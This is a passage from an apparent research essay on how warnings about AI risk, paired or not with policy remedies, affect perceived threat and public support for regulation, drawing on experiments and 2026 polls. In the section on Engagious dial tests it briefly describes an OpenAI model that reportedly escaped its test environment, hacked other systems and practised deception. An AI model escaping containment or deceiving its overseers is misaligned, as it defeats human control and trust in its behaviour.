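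Participants then rated Dr Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale. The table gives the change from the version with no remedy.

| Topic | Uncontroversial law | Controversial law |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

*Statistically significant.

Only the proposal for compulsory flu shots reduced the scientist's credibility, by about 0.27 standard deviations. In three other cases, adding the remedy made the scientist more credible than the warning alone did. These results count against a general rule that scientists lose trust when they propose a law, and are some evidence against the idea that a contentious remedy makes people suspect the source. Compulsory flu shots were the most controversial of the eight proposals in the researchers' pretest, and every reader would have to get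 one. A licence for AI developers would apply to only a few companies, so it may provoke less resistance.

However, Beall and colleagues measured trust in the scientist, not belief in the danger. A reader might think Dr Wilson honest and competent and still decide that climate change is less serious than he says. The averages also combine supporters and opponents of each policy, so the near-zero climate result could mean that the controversial law changed nobody's opinion of Dr Wilson, or that he gained credibility with its supporters and lost it with its opponents.

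### Predictions for AI

If remedies reassure people, a warning about AI paired with a remedy should produce lower perceived threat than the same warning alone. Supporters and opponents of licensing should both worry less, as long as they believe that licensing would work and is likely to happen. The drop should be larger when the message describes a safeguard already in force than when it describes a bill that Congress might pass.

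Solution aversion should lower perceived threat only among people who oppose the remedy in the message. Someone who objects to licensing but not to safety testing should take the danger less seriously when the message proposes licensing, but not when it proposes testing. The law's chance of passing should matter much less, and a law about to pass might even provoke more resistance.

The average change in perceived threat across a whole sample may not show whether a proposed remedy affected only its opponents or slightly reassured everyone. In the Rethink Priorities poll, an estimated 21% of Americans opposed a federal agency to regulate AI. If a message proposing such an agency lowered perceived threat by half a point on a seven-point scale among those opponents and had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by 0.21 × 0.5, or about 0.1 points. The average would fall by about the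 same amount if the message lowered everyone's perceived threat by 0.1 points.

Aversion could also be present when the average doesn't change, because people who like a remedy may become more willing to believe in the problem that justifies it. In the same poll, 70% supported the agency. If those supporters became 0.15 points more worried, the average would rise by 0.7 × 0.15, or about 0.1 points, canceling the drop among opponents. Researchers would see no overall effect, even though the message had pushed supporters and opponents further apart.

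## The case that a remedy changes little

A simpler reason why adding a remedy might leave the average unchanged is that most people already want the government to regulate AI. On this view, a reader who learns that Congress could license AI companies would have supported that policy anyway. She doubts that AI could kill millions of people, and the proposal gives her no evidence that it could. Campaigners should therefore concentrate on making the danger believable, and it matters little whether they name a law at the end.

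Readers may also think of the remedy themselves, as drivers could with the film about texting at the wheel. Someone who already believes the government should control AI may think of regulation when she reads a warning that doesn't mention it. For her, the threat-only message and the paired message would be nearly the same.

### How a ceiling hides an effect

Suppose a warning persuades one in five of the people who don't yet support licensing, and adding a remedy persuades one in five of the people who remain unpersuaded. The table shows what the results would be for two hypothetical populations, one starting at 50% support and the other at 85%.

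| | Starts at 50% | Starts at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% | 85% |
| Threat-only | 60% | 88% |
| Paired | 68% | 90.4% |
| Added by the remedy | 8 points | 2.4 points |

The remedy is equally persuasive in both populations, but it adds less than a third as much in the second because fewer people are left to persuade. Researchers would need about 560 people in each of the two arms to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point difference, and about 2,600 in each for the 2.4-point difference. With 1,000 people per arm, they would miss the smaller difference more often than not, and might wrongly conclude that the remedy did nothing.

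Even this probably overstates the remedy's effect. The last few opponents of a popular policy are likely to be the firmest, so a message may persuade far fewer than one in five of them.

A ceiling effect only limits increases. With support at 85%, a remedy that people disliked could still lower it substantially, so a ceiling can explain why a remedy didn't raise support but not why it didn't reduce it. A ceiling also applies to one outcome at a time, so support for a law may have almost no room to rise while perceived threat has plenty.

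### Support for regulation in 2026

On some questions, support is already so high that it has little room to rise. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 86% of American adults wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

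Other questions leave more room for support to rise. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from October, 66% want more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% want less. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% say the government has done too little. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% favour strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% favour minimal regulation to promote innovation.

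Whether there is a ceiling therefore depends on the question. A message that persuaded one in five of the remaining people would gain less than 3 points on the Quinnipiac question and about 8 on the Rutgers one. Mentioning a downside doesn't explain the gap, since Quinnipiac's question mentioned one too. It may matter more that Rutgers offered innovation as a reason to choose the opposite answer. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI and found that wording and answer options made a clear difference. In one survey that offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it.

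The differences between parties suggest a way to check for a ceiling effect, in which support is already too high for a remedy to raise it much. In the Navigator Research poll, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more regulation. If a remedy persuaded one in five of the rest, support would rise by about 5 points among Democrats and 9 among independents. If an experiment found no gain in any of the three groups, the result would need an explanation other than a ceiling.

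### Do people doubt the danger?

Recent polls give less support to the idea that people doubt the danger. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Most Americans also worry that AI models will harm people by acting on their own, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*.

However, people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and someone who put the chance at 2% could reasonably say she was concerned. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked about likelihood and estimated that only 22% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within fifty years. Opinion may have shifted since then, so the difference in wording may not explain the whole gap between the two polls.

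Since 2023, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Yet most Republicans want more AI regulation. These figures come from different polls, and conservatives and Republicans don't fully overlap, but the results suggest that many people on the right want AI regulation without fearing that AI will end humanity.

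### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

The dial tests by Engagious point the same way. The first round took place on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August. Engagious recommends a script with four steps:

1. Current problems, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. An emerging problem, namely the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception.
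3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, or AI threatens humans by itself.
4. Government action, on the grounds that the leading companies do not take safety seriously.

The fourth step contains six policies:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies must report worrying incidents.
- Companies must have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
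- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centres.

The first-round participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If people in general do too, campaigners don't need to frighten them about extinction to win their support, and can gain little more support by arguing for the policies.

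But the policies may have been popular for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. More say over data centres appeals to people who worry about their electricity bills, but does little to stop an AI system that has escaped human control. Chip controls appeal to people who worry about China, and the conservatives worried about China more than the liberals did. The script also included warnings about jobs, children and privacy before it reached the policies, and these may have raised support among listeners who dismissed the talk of catastrophe.

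The script did much worse at making catastrophe seem plausible. In the first round it relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Distrust of the messengers may be part of the reason. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of adults said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Liberals may also have been easier to convince because more of them were already worried.

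The story of the escaped OpenAI model, which replaced these warnings in the second round, was much more convincing. Engagious calls it the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. As the third view predicts, a real event made the danger more believable when a list of policies had not.

Engagious also changed parts of the script other than the incident, though. It dropped the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which participants did not believe was true of them, and said instead that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also acknowledged that the dangers sound like science fiction, and participants then brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves. Admitting that a claim sounds far-fetched may make listeners more willing to consider it, so this change could account for part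 of the improvement.

Focus groups are small, and people in them can influence one another. Without random assignment, the second set of people may simply have been more receptive, or the news in August may have made them so. Engagious does not report the number of participants, their dial scores, or who paid for the tests.

Some of the reactions count against the third view. Conservatives were more receptive to specific policies than to "more regulation" as a concept, because they mistrusted bureaucracy. If a warning doesn't name a remedy, they may imagine the kind they dislike. Naming a narrower policy could then make a difference, even though most conservatives would support it once they heard it.

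Liberals in the second round liked the specific policies, but some expected companies to break them or government to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men feared that American rules would not restrain China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. People can evidently support a policy while doubting that it would work, so explaining well how a remedy would be enforced might raise response efficacy without changing support.

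### Ranking the dangers

A larger study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested 18 short warnings on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three warnings covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk.

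The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the best and the worst. If a participant picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D, so only the order of B and C remains unknown.

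The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. In this study each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). If people picked one as best 1,400 times and as worst 500 times, its score would be (1,400 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or about +0.26.

The jobs theme had the highest average score. Children also did very well, with the most consistent scores across its three messages. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

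The theme of a message mattered more than its tactic (such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story). Messages about jobs and children did better than the others whatever the tactic, although stating the risk made them even stronger. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this is because people respond to harms they can easily picture and relate to themselves, and avoid reminders of death. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The format of the messages may also explain the result. The researchers kept them as similar in length as possible, and in a short message a new theme changes the whole subject, while a new tactic changes only how that subject is presented.

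Three messages are a small sample for judging a theme. One message sharply lowered the average for mental health. Its speaker had found AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been about zero. Recruiting more participants would not have solved this problem, because it came from the small number of messages.

MaxDiff also can't show whether any message persuaded anyone. In every question, people pick one best and one worst message, so the scores of all 18 messages average out at about zero however good or bad the messages are. If every message doubled people's willingness to sign a petition, the scores could be the same as if none had any effect. Existential risk came last because people thought the other messages were more likely to make them act. A warning about extinction might still increase their support for regulation,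 but testing that would require a control arm.

Like the participants in the study by Kotcher and colleagues, these people were predicting what would motivate them. Their prediction looks doubtful for the winning theme, jobs. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

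The study varied the danger and the tactic in its messages, but not whether they proposed a policy, so it offers evidence about which warnings people find compelling but not about what a remedy adds to them. The paper's data on internet searches are slightly more relevant. Worldwide searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and a summit on AI safety later that year. They rose in late August 2025, when news outlets reported suicides linked to chatbots. Perhaps a concrete harm makes people look for a remedy unprompted, though the news reports may have mentioned regulation.

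The ranking is also more than a year old. In October 2026, Navigator Research asked Americans for their top two concerns about AI. Safety and security came first with 44%, ahead of the economy with 35%. The safety and security category combined AI threatening humanity with cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons, so extinction may still have been a minor part of it.

### What a remedy could still change

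People can agree with a policy in a poll without caring much about it. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the share of Americans who wanted more regulation rose by only six points in the Navigator Research polls. Over the same period, the share who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress tripled from 7% to 21%. AI still ranked far behind inflation and the cost of living, at 61%. A message has much more room to change how highly people rank AI than whether they want it regulated.

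Politicians can ignore a popular policy that few voters rank highly. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, political elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. A specific bill might make AI a higher priority for voters by giving them something to ask candidates about, or a lower one if they assumed Congress was already dealing with it. The polls can't show which of these happens, because nobody assigned respondents to hear about a bill.

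Support can also become firmer without becoming more common. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara reported in May 2026 that 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% very urgent. A remedy that moved people from the second answer to the first would not change the combined figure of 77%.

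Firm support would matter most once opponents argued back. Engagious also played a script in favour of rapid AI development to its participants, who disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy. That is a good sign for supporters of regulation, but Engagious considered the script's arguments weak, and a well-funded campaign might find better ones. A message that explained how a law would work could leave people better prepared to defend it.

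People can also agree that somebody should regulate AI without agreeing on who should do it. A large majority in the Rethink Priorities poll backed an agency like the Food and Drug Administration. But when Navigator Research asked people in 2026 to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 33% chose such an agency, while 48% chose independent experts outside government and the industry. These results are consistent, since a person can support an agency and trust others more, but they suggest that support for a particular remedy may be weaker than answers to a yes-or-no question would indicate. That is one reason to ask people to choose between policies, as the AI Policy Institute has done.

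The gap between agreeing and acting is probably wider still. Some researchers now measure willingness to act directly. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes one such trial, which the Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults. Suppose 86% of people support safety standards after either message, but 1% write to Congress after the warning alone and 2% after the warning paired with a remedy. The remedy would have doubled the number of letters without changing support. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each arm and would have to count letters as well as opinions.

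## What experiments with texts about AI found

Trippenbach and colleagues ranked warnings without a control arm, but other researchers have compared texts about AI with a control. Most of them varied the danger described and left out remedies, while one team attached a policy promise to every text. A master's student at Oxford came closest to comparing a threat-only message with one that paired the threat with a policy solution.

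### What a warning does by itself

Warnings of catastrophe make AI seem more dangerous. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, all on one theme: catastrophic dangers, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ mainly in content.

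In the first experiment, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the rise was 0.25 points, roughly the effect of one reader in four moving up a point and the rest not changing. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points and much less certain. The p-value went from 0.04 to 0.25 when Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all were false, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

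Their main question was whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the difference narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

Capability is only part of perceived threat, and people in the third experiment rated existential risks as less likely than present harms. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policies and a petition for responsible AI, but they report no results for either in the main text of their article. They varied the kind of danger or benefit in the headlines, but not whether the headlines proposed a remedy.

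A warning may also raise support for regulation without proposing any. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, studied a milder danger, the electricity AI uses. They had 2,142 Americans read a favourable text about AI and the environment, an unfavourable one, or nothing. The unfavourable text warned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. It proposed no policy. Whether a text credited a scientist or a news article made almost no difference.

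Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and the unfavourable text lowered the average rating by 29 points. It raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points on a scale of the same length. The researchers tested for an effect only in the predicted direction (a one-sided test) and got p = 0.027. A two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the gain in support is far less certain than the change in belief.

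The control average was 41.7 out of 100, so a ceiling effect doesn't easily explain why support rose so little. Supporters of pairing warnings with remedies might say that readers needed a reason to think regulation would work. The experiment can't test this because none of the texts argued for regulation.

Other warnings have had no visible effect on policy views. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineering to nursing, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date. The forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing their jobs, but support for retraining and for a universal basic income barely changed.

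Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more credible than a forecast of imminent disruption. If so, making a danger sound closer can weaken a warning, with or without a remedy.

Brodeur and colleagues may have found larger effects because they asked about regulating the harm their text described, whereas retraining and a basic income only help people cope with losing a job. That can't be the whole explanation, since Menon and Zhang also asked about limits on automation.

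### A warning with a promise attached

The largest of these experiments used paired messages but had no threat-only arm. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician who said that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, then promised policies to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement with a promise to promote the technology, or a balanced statement that promised both. The control group read no statement.

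In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points. The effect was largest in Italy, at 10.8 points, and smallest in Germany, where it was 2.7 points and not statistically significant.

Without a threat-only arm, nobody can tell what effect the promise had. It may even have lowered demand by persuading some readers that politicians were already dealing with the problem.

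The pessimistic statement did not make people noticeably more willing to sign a petition. Participants could choose a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced petition on Change.org, or none. About 45% of the control group chose one, and the pessimistic statement raised that share by 0.8 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by 3.0 and 3.5 points, respectively.

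The effect on opinion may not have lasted either. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no difference between the arms in demand for intervention. If this smaller sample was split between the arms in the same proportions as the original, it would have had a good chance of detecting an effect of the original size, but it could easily have missed one half that size. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government between the two surveys may also have masked the effect of a short text.

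Even the first result probably overstates the statement's effect outside the experiment, because few people study a politician's speech as closely as participants had to read this text. They had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue with the survey, and they could go back and reread it.

### A frightening article, a hopeful one and a mixture

Johanna Roniger ran the closest thing to a direct test for her master's dissertation at Oxford, which she wrote in the summer of 2023. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control arm or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused them or because they escaped human control. The articles differed in what they did with this:

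- The fear article dealt only with the risks.
- The hope article took a more optimistic view and described promising efforts to reduce the risks.
- The mixed article began like the fear article and ended like the hope article.

The fear article describes only a threat, and the mixed article comes closest to pairing a threat with a solution. The hope article also combines a danger with efforts against it, but in a gentler tone. "Efforts to reduce the risks" covers more than concrete policies, so the experiment tests good news about risk reduction as much as it tests a proposed law. No group read about the efforts without the danger, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect of one depends on the other.

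**Perceived risk.** Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Ratings were highest after the fear article, lower after the mixed article, and lowest after the hope article. Roniger found the same pattern when she asked how likely an existential catastrophe was within five years and within ten years.

The fear article most clearly affected the two ends of the scale. The share of people who gave the lowest rating, extremely low risk, was a third of that in the control arm, while the share who gave the highest rose from 2% to 9%. With 300 people in each arm, that would be an increase from 6 people to 27. The drop in the lowest rating is the opposite of what should happen if threat-only messages drove many readers into denial. Readers did show some resistance in another way. They found the fear article less credible than the others, which offset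 part of its effect.

The ratings may have been lower after the mixed article because it reassured readers, or because half of it was about something else and it therefore contained fewer frightening passages.

Roniger reused the Rethink Priorities question about a federal agency to regulate AI. All three articles, including the frightening one that offered no remedy, raised support significantly above the control arm. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three were not significant.

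Support for a six-month pause on some AI development was highest after the fear article. People who felt more fear supported a pause more, while those who felt more hope supported it less. Older people and women were also more supportive. The question, again following Rethink Priorities, began with a summary of different opinions on a pause, so even the control arm read a little about the debate before answering.

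People who read either the fear article or the hope article were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information about AI risk and start a conversation about it in the next six months. Roniger does not list the mixed article among the significant results.

These results give little support to the idea that a warning works best when a remedy follows it. The mixed article was the only one that broadly followed Witte's model, which is to frighten people and then offer them a solution. It did not rank first on any of the first three outcomes and had no clear effect on the fourth. But with about 300 people in each arm, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller differences between the articles.

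### Why the hopeful article may have worked

Roniger used mediation analysis to ask why the hope article did so well on the agency question. This method divides the effect of a text into a part that runs through some belief or feeling, called a mediator, and a part that doesn't. The researcher first estimates how much the text changes the mediator. She then estimates how much support rises with the mediator among people who read the same text. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, and the rest of the total is the direct effect:

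total effect = (text's effect on mediator × mediator's effect on support) + direct effect

An effect can have several mediators, and some may raise the outcome while others lower it. The invented numbers below compare a hope article with a fear article on seven-point scales.

| Mediator | Hope article minus fear article | Change in support per point | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | −1.0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
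| Belief that regulation would work | +0.4 | +0.40 | +0.16 |
| Credibility of the article | +0.3 | +0.20 | +0.06 |

The three indirect effects add up to 0.12. If average support were 0.15 points higher after the hope article, the mediators would account for most of the difference, and the direct effect would be 0.03.

According to Roniger, people who felt more fear supported the agency more, so the hope article should have lost some support by frightening people less. It made up for this at least partly because its readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. She concluded that conveying that regulation would work seems to matter even more than fear for winning support.

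This is the best evidence from an AI experiment that response efficacy matters, and it fits the argument for remedies. It may also explain why the three articles had such similar results on this question. A fear article may gain support by alarming people but lose some by leaving them doubtful about regulation, while a hope article may reassure them about regulation but alarm them less.

However, mediation analysis can't prove that people supported regulation because they thought it would work. Roniger assigned the articles at random, so the articles probably caused the differences between the arms in how effective people thought regulation would be. But the belief itself wasn't randomly assigned. Within each arm, people who held it differed in other ways from people who didn't, which could explain their support.

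Trust in government, for example, could raise both belief in regulation and support for it. Suppose the half of readers who trust the government rate the effectiveness of regulation at 5 and their support for an agency at 6, while the other half give ratings of 3 and 4. Support then appears to rise by one point for every extra point of effectiveness, even if trust causes both. Now suppose an article raises everyone's belief in regulation by half a point and changes nobody's support. A mediation analysis would report an indirect effect of 0.5 × 1 = +0.5 and a direct effect of −0.5. The indirect effect makes it look as if persuading people that regulation works raises their support, although in this example it doesn't.

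Causation could also run the other way, since a reader who already wants an agency has a motive to say that it would do its job. Adjusting for trust, party and other traits accounts only for traits that the researcher measured.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than stories built on statistics. According to the mediation analysis, this was because people found the stories about individuals more vivid. The same problem arises here, because people who take a danger seriously may find a story about it more vivid for that reason.

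To test whether response efficacy drives support, researchers would have to vary it directly. They could give all participants the same warning and the same proposal for an agency, and show a randomly chosen half evidence that such agencies work.

### What else differed between the articles

Roniger wrote one article for each of the three arms. She wrote them all herself to keep them comparable, and she asked people what they felt so that she could partly separate the emotions from everything else. When a reader from the Existential Risk Observatory, which also campaigns on AI risk, suggested that something other than emotion might explain the results, she agreed that there were certainly other differences. A clumsy paragraph or a striking example could still make one article do better than another. Testing several articles of each kind would help with this, but recruiting 12,000 people instead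 of 1,200 would not, because they would all read the same three texts.

The hope article also combined a more optimistic tone with descriptions of efforts to reduce the risk, so either could have made it more credible or made regulation seem more effective. A campaigner therefore can't use the results for any of the three articles to predict the effect of adding a licensing proposal to a grim warning while keeping its tone grim.

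Roniger had six measures of perceived risk, two policy questions and two questions about future engagement. Four arms make six pairs, so comparing every pair on all ten outcomes would take 60 tests. If none of the articles had any effect, about three of those tests would still be significant at the 5% level. The large shifts after the fear article are unlikely to be due to chance, but the small effects on reading and talking could be.

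Roniger called the work highly imperfect. It was her first study of this kind. She said she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and she had trouble deciding which statistical analyses to use. She described some of the findings as exploratory and wanted other researchers to validate them. She also thought it hard to draw firm recommendations from one study, and mostly advised communicators to be clear about what they wanted to achieve. That advice follows from her results, since the fear article did best for perceived risk and the pause, and the hope article had the highest average for the agency.

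### Opinion since the experiments

Much of this evidence is two or three years old. Roniger did her work within a year of ChatGPT's release, Hoes and Gilardi finished in June 2024, and Battiston and colleagues finished that November. Only Brodeur and colleagues ran their experiment as recently as 2025.

In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to a YouGov poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Polls from 2026 suggest that demand for rules is now at least as strong, and that it persists when people have to choose between policies. In June, 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, and having no regulation always lost.

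In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. The share was 50% among Democrats and 32% among Republicans.

The parties have also switched places on which is more worried about the larger danger from AI. Roniger found that Republicans perceived more risk from AI than others did but were less willing to regulate it, and she singled them out for further research. By 2026, YouGov found liberals considerably more worried than conservatives that AI could end humanity. A threat-only message might therefore have more effect on conservatives today than it did in 2023, and less on liberals, many of whom already accept the warning.

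It is harder to say how much a policy solution would add to a warning now. In 2023, many people were encountering the idea of an AI catastrophe for the first time. Readers who already accept the danger may be more willing to consider whether a particular law would work, but none of these experiments varied only whether readers already accepted the danger.

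## Whether a remedy reduces fatalism and leads to action

Naming a remedy could win a reader's support for it without making her less fatalistic or more likely to act. To act, she would probably need to believe that the policy would work, that the government would adopt it, and that her own effort would matter.

A message can easily address one of these beliefs and neglect the others. For example, the invented message about licensing in the first section covered only what a licence would do. It gave readers no reason to expect Congress to act, such as a count of likely votes, and didn't suggest anything they could do themselves.

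### How the beliefs combine

In the earlier example, a licensing law that would halve the risk from AI had a 20% chance of adoption, so the expected reduction in risk was 10%. If good evidence persuaded a reader that the law would remove 80% of the risk, the expected reduction would rise to 16%. But if she gave the law only a 2% chance of adoption, the same evidence would raise the expected reduction from 1% to only 1.6%. Even if she became certain that the law would remove all of the risk, the expected reduction would be only 2%, so she would remain a fatalist.

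Evidence about licensing also gives a person no reason to write a letter if she believes that politicians ignore people like her. A message should address whichever belief is weakest. Experiments on climate change show which belief that might be and how hard each one is to change.

### News stories about climate policy

Hart and Feldman (2016), in *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*, tried to change such beliefs one at a time. They randomly assigned 1,426 Americans to seven arms of 200 to 208 people. People in the control arm read nothing. Everyone else read a short news story, presented as an Associated Press report, about heat waves, floods and other harms from climate change. The story also described a carbon tax for half the readers in each arm and investment in renewable energy for the other half.

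The stories differed in their headline and second paragraph. Three were encouraging. One said that many people can take political action on the climate, another that the government responds when the public calls for action, and the third that government policies can help stop the harm. The other three were discouraging and said the opposite about the same subjects.

Everyone then rated three kinds of efficacy from 1 to 7. Response efficacy, as before, is the belief that the policy would work. External efficacy is a person's belief that the government listens to people like them. Internal efficacy is a person's belief that they understand the issue well enough to take part and are able to do so. Internal efficacy is narrower than the belief that one's effort would matter, since a person can feel able to write to an official but expect the letter to go unread.

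The table shows how each pair of stories affected the belief it was meant to change.

| Belief | Control | Encouraging story | Discouraging story |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am able to take part (internal) | 4.51 | 4.87* | 4.37 |
| The government listens (external) | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.02* |
| The policy would work (response) | 4.74 | 4.83 | 4.54 |

*Significantly different from the control arm.

Reading that the policy would work did not significantly change any of the three beliefs. Response efficacy rose by 0.09 points, or about 0.06 standard deviations, and the averages for the other two beliefs were slightly lower than in the control arm.

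Comparing the two stories about whether the policy would work is more informative, because both contained the same warning and policies. Response efficacy was 0.29 points higher after the encouraging story than after the discouraging one. Based on the published averages and spreads, that difference is about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The argument may have influenced readers, but the effect was small at best.

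People in the control arm already leaned towards thinking that climate laws would work (4.74, where 4 is neutral) and against thinking that the government listens to them (3.35). A message that argues for a remedy may therefore address the belief that least needs strengthening. News coverage may have the same problem. In earlier work, Hart and Feldman found that about a third of climate stories on American television news discussed whether action would be effective, while few discussed whether ordinary people could act or whether the government would respond.

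The low belief in government was also hard to raise. The story about a responsive government did not change external efficacy, while the story about an unresponsive one lowered it by a third of a point. If AI is similar, a campaigner who tells readers that Congress has ignored every warning may make them more fatalistic, even if she then proposes a good law.

Hart and Feldman also asked how likely people were to do five things in the next year, such as contacting officials, joining a rally or signing a petition. They could compare the intentions of people who had read different stories, whereas Kotcher and colleagues asked people to choose the most motivating message. Adding the direct and indirect effects in Hart and Feldman's mediation analysis gives each story's total effect on intentions, measured on a seven-point scale. The story about people's ability to act raised intentions by about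 0.29 points, which is close to the smallest effect that groups of this size can distinguish from chance. The story that the policy would work raised them by about 0.05 points.

The discouraging stories did not make people give up. By the same calculation, intentions were 0.11 to 0.15 points higher after each story than in the control group. These differences are too small to mean much, but they don't support the idea that readers withdraw when they hear about a danger and are told that little can be done.

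People who believed more strongly that the policy would work intended to do more. Each extra point on this belief, called response efficacy, went with 0.37 more points of intention, a stronger link than for either of the other beliefs. As with Johanna Roniger's mediation analysis, this doesn't prove that the belief caused the intention. Even if it did, a story that barely changes the belief would have little effect on intention through it.

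None of the seven groups read only about the harms, so the experiment can't show what the policy added to the warning. The same researchers' 2015 experiment on climate activism came closer to showing this. According to Hart and Feldman's summary, information about efficacy generally made people more hopeful and less afraid. Both hope and fear were associated with stronger intentions to act, so the gain in hope partly offset the loss of fear. This is consistent with both the case for remedies and the case against them, and may explain why a remedy's total effect is often so small.

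### Knowing that an action works

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) found that people can become more convinced that an action works without becoming more willing to take it. The study randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 short interventions or to a control group that did nothing. Each intervention had about 370 to 430 participants.

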